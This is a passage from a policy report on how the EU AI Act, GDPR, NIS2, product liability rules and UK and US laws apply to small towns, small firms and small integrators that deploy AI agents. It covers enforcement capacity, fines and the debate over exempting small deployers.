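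This also affects the shared IT bodies that could do most of the work for small towns. Under the same recommendation, an enterprise generally can't be an SME if public bodies control 25% or more of it. If ten villages jointly own a five-person IT company that builds a benefits agent, the company would probably have to complete the full technical documentation, while a private competitor of the same size could use the short form.

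## Whether the rules are enforced and which other laws apply

National authorities have had the power to enforce the AI Act against towns and small firms since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). By early December, none appears to have announced a fine or an order against a town or small firm. For now, a small organisation in the EU is more likely to face enforcement under data protection law than under the AI Act. Regulators have already used data protection law against municipalities that tried out AI.

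### Who would check a town or a small firm

Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market or in use and enforces the Act against both providers and deployers. The EU's AI Office mainly supervises companies that make general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, it also takes over when one company provides both the model and the system built on it.

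The invented town's integrator built its agent on another company's model, so a national authority would be responsible for supervising it. If the cleaning company used a Google agent running on Google's own Gemini, the AI Office would check Google's compliance. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, warns that this division of supervision could cause difficulties, particularly with agents.

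Nine countries, including Germany, Ireland and Sweden, have given or plan to give enforcement tasks to their telecoms regulators, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). Staff at these regulators know phone companies well but have probably never inspected a local government.

### How many countries have named an authority

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 member countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries as awaiting a final national decision.

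On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, counted nine countries that had named both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves outside assessors. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither. Of the 21 countries in Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a full AI law in force. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, according to Schäfer, in *Bundesnetzagentur*, which brings the number of countries that have named both authorities to at least ten.

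A later count in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) looks much better. It lists 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of 1 September, and treats only Bulgaria and Iceland as undecided. But the list includes bodies in Austria and Belgium that, in June, were only expected to be designated. Twelve of the database's 72 entries also lack a primary source, and a total of 41 is hard to reconcile with the 15 authorities that the Future of Life Institute reports for Ireland alone. The 2,000 in CMS's title must count something else, perhaps every existing product safety body. At least ten countries therefore have a working authority in late 2026, and probably many more, but none of these counts establishes the exact number.

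Even when a country has formally appointed authorities, residents may have nowhere to complain. Denmark named its authorities in a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no complaint route. The 2025 law may have covered only the rules that applied at the time.

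### Whether the authorities have enough staff

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Europe's authorities lack the staff to enforce the Act against agents. Assessing an agent takes specialists, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Senior technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000. The paper's funders include the Israel Science Foundation and two philanthropic funds. Two of its authors work with The Future Society, which campaigns for full enforcement of Europe's rules on the most advanced models.

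The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a figure of about 40 for the safety unit in the autumn. But these people deal with the companies that make models and would not inspect a town.

National staffing matters more for small deployers, but figures are scarce. Germany's draft law planned 100 full-time posts at its national body, which would also run a supervised test scheme and a help desk. If all 100 people only inspected municipalities, each spending one week per municipality and working 45 weeks a year, they could inspect 4,500 a year. Inspecting all of Germany's 11,000 municipalities once would take them almost two and a half years and leave no time for inspecting companies.

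Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that inspectors would find much to enforce. They argue that although providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. This may be too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which can include those measures.

The paper's point about classification is harder to rebut. It cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% of 106 AI uses in one of the Act's risk categories. The study tested a draft of the Act, but the official guidelines on high-risk uses are still a draft too. An authority acting against a town could spend months arguing about which rules apply.

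### How a case would begin

Authorities can learn about a problem from documents that organisations must file, from outsiders or from their own investigations. A small deployer currently has almost nothing to file. From December 2027, public bodies must send authorities their fundamental rights assessments for high-risk uses. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November. Until December 2027, a case against a town would most likely start with a complaint.

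Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Suppose a resident thinks the town's chat agent is hiding the fact that it is AI:

1. The resident finds the national contact point and describes the conversation.
2. The authority writes to the town, and the clerk replies that the integrator runs the agent.
3. The authority asks the integrator for documents and works out who the provider is.
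4. It tells the provider to add a notice, and may fine the provider or restrict the agent if nothing changes.

If the chatbot carries the supplier's name, the town is no longer part of the case at step 3, but if it carries the town's name, the town may be the provider.

The authorities can do much more than send letters. Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced inspections, access to data sets and, under certain conditions, access to source code among their powers. But the resident can't sue under the AI Act if the authority does nothing. The Commission has opened an online complaint tool, though 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it covers only matters within the AI Office's remit.

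Publicly known enforcement concerns the largest companies. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, according to Uuk. National officials shared their experiences of market surveillance at an EU meeting the same month. The lack of cases against small deployers doesn't show that they comply. The enforcement powers are four months old, the strictest rules don't apply yet, and informal corrections, such as a town fixing its chatbot after a call from the regulator, would go unreported.

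### How large the fines could be

The fine for breaching the transparency rules can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for most companies and the lower one for SMEs. If the cleaning company has a turnover of €600,000, it could pay at most €18,000.

The town isn't an SME, so the Act's maximum fine for it is €15 million, or €1,875 for each of its 8,000 residents. An authority is unlikely to impose a fine near that limit, because fines must be proportionate. The Act also lets each country decide to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies.

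Data protection law also lets each country decide whether to fine public authorities and how much. Germany generally doesn't fine them, Ireland caps most such fines at €1 million, and Sweden caps them at 10 million kronor. These countries may well treat the AI Act in a similar way. One argument for not fining towns is that the residents whose rights were violated would pay the fine through their taxes. An order to fix the agent or switch it off would help them more, and a town would take that order seriously if it no longer had staff to do the agent's work, such as answering the phone.

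### Which other laws cover small organisations

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can fall under several EU laws at once, depending on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that answers customers is subject to transparency and data protection rules. If it also screens CVs, the AI Act's high-risk rules and the limits on automated decisions also apply. The paper advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A small deployer can use the same list.

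The table shows whether the main laws and standards apply to the two invented organisations and a small integrator. The UK and US rows show what would apply if the organisations were based there.

| Law or standard | Town of 8,000 | Firm of 12 | Integrator with three staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU security directive (NIS2) | Only if the country includes local government | Normally no | Normally no |
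| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably not | Not for merely using an agent | Yes, for agents it makes |
| UK AI principles | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |
| UK algorithmic transparency standard | Voluntary | No | No |
| Texas AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California and New York laws on advanced AI | No | No | No |

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and small organisations must follow its main rules. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to German companies using AI than the new AI regulator does. The consultancy behind this blog has an interest in saying so, but the claim is probably right for small deployers, since nearly all their agents handle names, addresses or messages.

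Under the GDPR, the town is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use residents' data. The integrator that handles the data for the town is a "processor", and the two need a written contract. The integrator may use the data only on the town's instructions, needs permission to bring in other companies such as the agent platform, and must delete or return the data when its work ends. Staff who paste case notes into personal ChatGPT accounts bypass these safeguards, so the town may be in breach even if no data leaks.

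A controller must carry out an impact assessment before any use that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The agent that reports streetlights probably doesn't need one, but an agent that assesses applications for housing support almost certainly does. One assessment can cover several similar uses, so the towns the integrator serves could share much of the work.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as rejecting a job application. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score draws heavily on it. By the same logic, a decision may still count as automated if a clerk approves everything the agent recommends. If the cleaning company's agent rejects applicants by itself, they can complain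 without waiting until December 2027, and they can sue for compensation if they have suffered damage.

Data protection authorities have fined municipal bodies over their use of AI, even in a small pilot. In January 2024, Italy's authority fined the city of Trento €50,000 over research projects that used AI to analyse street cameras, microphones and social media posts for signs of danger. The city had not anonymised the data properly or carried out an adequate impact assessment. In 2019, Sweden's authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) for testing facial recognition to record attendance. The trial involved 22 pupils and lasted three weeks.

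These systems weren't agents, and both places are much larger than the invented town. A Danish case about ordinary school software is closer to a small town's situation. In 2022, the Danish authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software in its schools because the municipality hadn't properly assessed the risks. The order went to Helsingør, although only Google could change how its product handled data. The authority later suspended the ban and, in 2024, ordered 53 municipalities to bring their use of the software into line with the law. A supplier has much more reason to negotiate with 53 municipalities than with a single town.

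### The NIS2 security directive

The NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors, including managed service providers, to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. It normally applies only to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Each country can decide whether to include local government.

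NIS2's size limit leaves out the integrator that could do the most damage. An integrator with three employees that works for 60 towns of 8,000 people each has access to systems that serve 480,000 residents. NIS2 would normally not cover it, while it would cover a company with 55 employees that manages IT for a few dozen dentists. National authorities can cover a small company if a failure would have serious consequences, but they first have to know that it exists.

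Unlike the AI Act, NIS2 does not apply the rule that stops a company controlled by public bodies from counting as an SME. The five-person IT company owned by ten villages would therefore normally be too small to fall under NIS2, although it can't use the AI Act's short forms for SMEs.

The directive may still affect small integrators through their customers. A hospital covered by NIS2 has to consider its suppliers' security, so it will probably put security terms in its contracts with them. A town that isn't covered can ask for the same terms, including notice of an incident within 24 hours.

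### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which helps the injured person when only the integrator has the logs.

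Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination on their own. If the water district's agent lets unsafe water into the pipes and somebody falls ill, the manufacturer may have to pay. A resident who loses a rent subsidy because the town's agent gave the wrong deadline gets nothing under this law. In small governments and firms, the second kind of harm is far more likely than the first.

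The integrator can be liable as the manufacturer of an agent if it builds the agent or substantially changes somebody else's. It can't use a contract to limit this liability towards an injured person. An MSP's cap of one year's fees therefore binds the cleaning company but not one of its clients who is hurt. A town that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, though a town that has one built under its own name might be. Even then, the directive covers only commercial activity, and answering residents' questions about bins probably isn't commercial.

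A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault in court, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Some members of the European Parliament have since proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act, according to Uuk.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law. Lyu and colleagues describe five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability) that the government expects existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The principles aren't statutory, so a resident can't take a council to court for ignoring them. According to the research they review, this approach leaves gaps if regulators lack the money or the mandate to act.

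The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what a public body should publish about an algorithmic tool it uses. Government policy makes it compulsory for central departments and some national agencies. Councils, the part of government residents deal with most often, can choose whether to use it.

Data protection law does bind councils and firms of any size. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to let software make important decisions alone, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and have a human review it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The regulator usually reprimands public bodies instead of fining them. In 2024, it reprimanded a school in Essex with about 1,200 pupils for introducing facial recognition in the canteen without an impact assessment.

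### The United States

American states differ too much to generalise easily. Dedyaev writes that by 2025 every state had adopted or begun measures on AI in public administration, but these include policies for state agencies that place no duty on towns.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, does cover small deployers. It requires government bodies, including those of cities and counties, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also prohibits businesses of any size from using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an agent that disadvantages some applicants by accident wouldn't break this rule. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and offenders first get 60 days to fix the problem. A separate Texas law requires yearly AI training for local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work.

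Colorado's 2024 law instead partly exempted small deployers of AI in areas such as hiring and housing. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees didn't need its own risk programme or impact assessment if it used the system as the developer intended, didn't train it on its own data, and passed on the developer's assessment. It still had to tell people about the AI and give them reasons for a refusal. Lawmakers postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so a firm in Colorado should check the current text.

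Some general IT rules apply to smaller organisations than the AI laws do. Ohio, for example, requires all its local governments, including townships, to have a cybersecurity programme and report incidents to the state within seven days.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this because regulators can identify a large company more easily than a high-risk use. But they point out that such laws may not cover the risks from capable agents that smaller organisations develop or deploy. The two laws could make a model safer before a town uses it, but they don't govern whether somebody gives it access to the clerk's mailbox.

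### Should small deployers be exempt?

Supporters of exemptions point out that the time needed to comply with a rule hardly depends on the size of the organisation. If a duty takes 40 hours a year, it uses about one in every 425 working hours at a town hall with ten employees, compared with one in 212,500 in a city with 5,000. The town's clerk would have to take those 40 hours from work that residents notice, such as issuing permits. Rules that nobody has time to read may also lead a town to give up an approved agent while its staff keep using ChatGPT privately.

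This is a serious reason to shorten the forms but a weak reason to reduce protection, because a bad decision does as much harm in a small organisation as in a large one. An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 people would remove safeguards from nearly half of the jobs in EU businesses. People who need housing support can't apply to a different town, though they can sometimes avoid a bad employer.

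An organization's size is also a poor measure of what an agent can do, as the three-person integrator shows. A threshold based on the agent's permissions and the number of people it affects would be harder to write but would leave fewer dangerous gaps.

The alternative is to put more duties on suppliers, for example by requiring them to deliver agents with narrow permissions, logs that the customer can read, a working stop button and a completed draft of any assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for assuming that deployers can manage risks using information from suppliers, and argue that deployers also need technical means to monitor and override an agent. An integrator could spread the work of meeting these duties across all the towns it serves.

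Supplier duties would also cost money, which the integrator would pass on, and a company with three employees might leave the market to larger competitors. Suppliers can't control everything. For example, the cleaning company's platform had no part in the decision to sort job applicants. The deployer would therefore have to remain responsible for what it uses the agent for, who reviews its decisions and where people can complain. Colorado's 2024 law came close to this division of responsibility, because a small firm lost its exemption if it used a system in a way the developer hadn't intended.

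Putting more of the duties on suppliers would also make enforcement more realistic. If each integrator served 60 municipalities, Germany's 11,000 municipalities would depend on about 183 companies. The 100 inspectors could check them all in less than two months, even if each inspection took four weeks. They would still need to visit a few town halls, because inspecting the integrator wouldn't show whether the clerk has time to read the requests before approving them.
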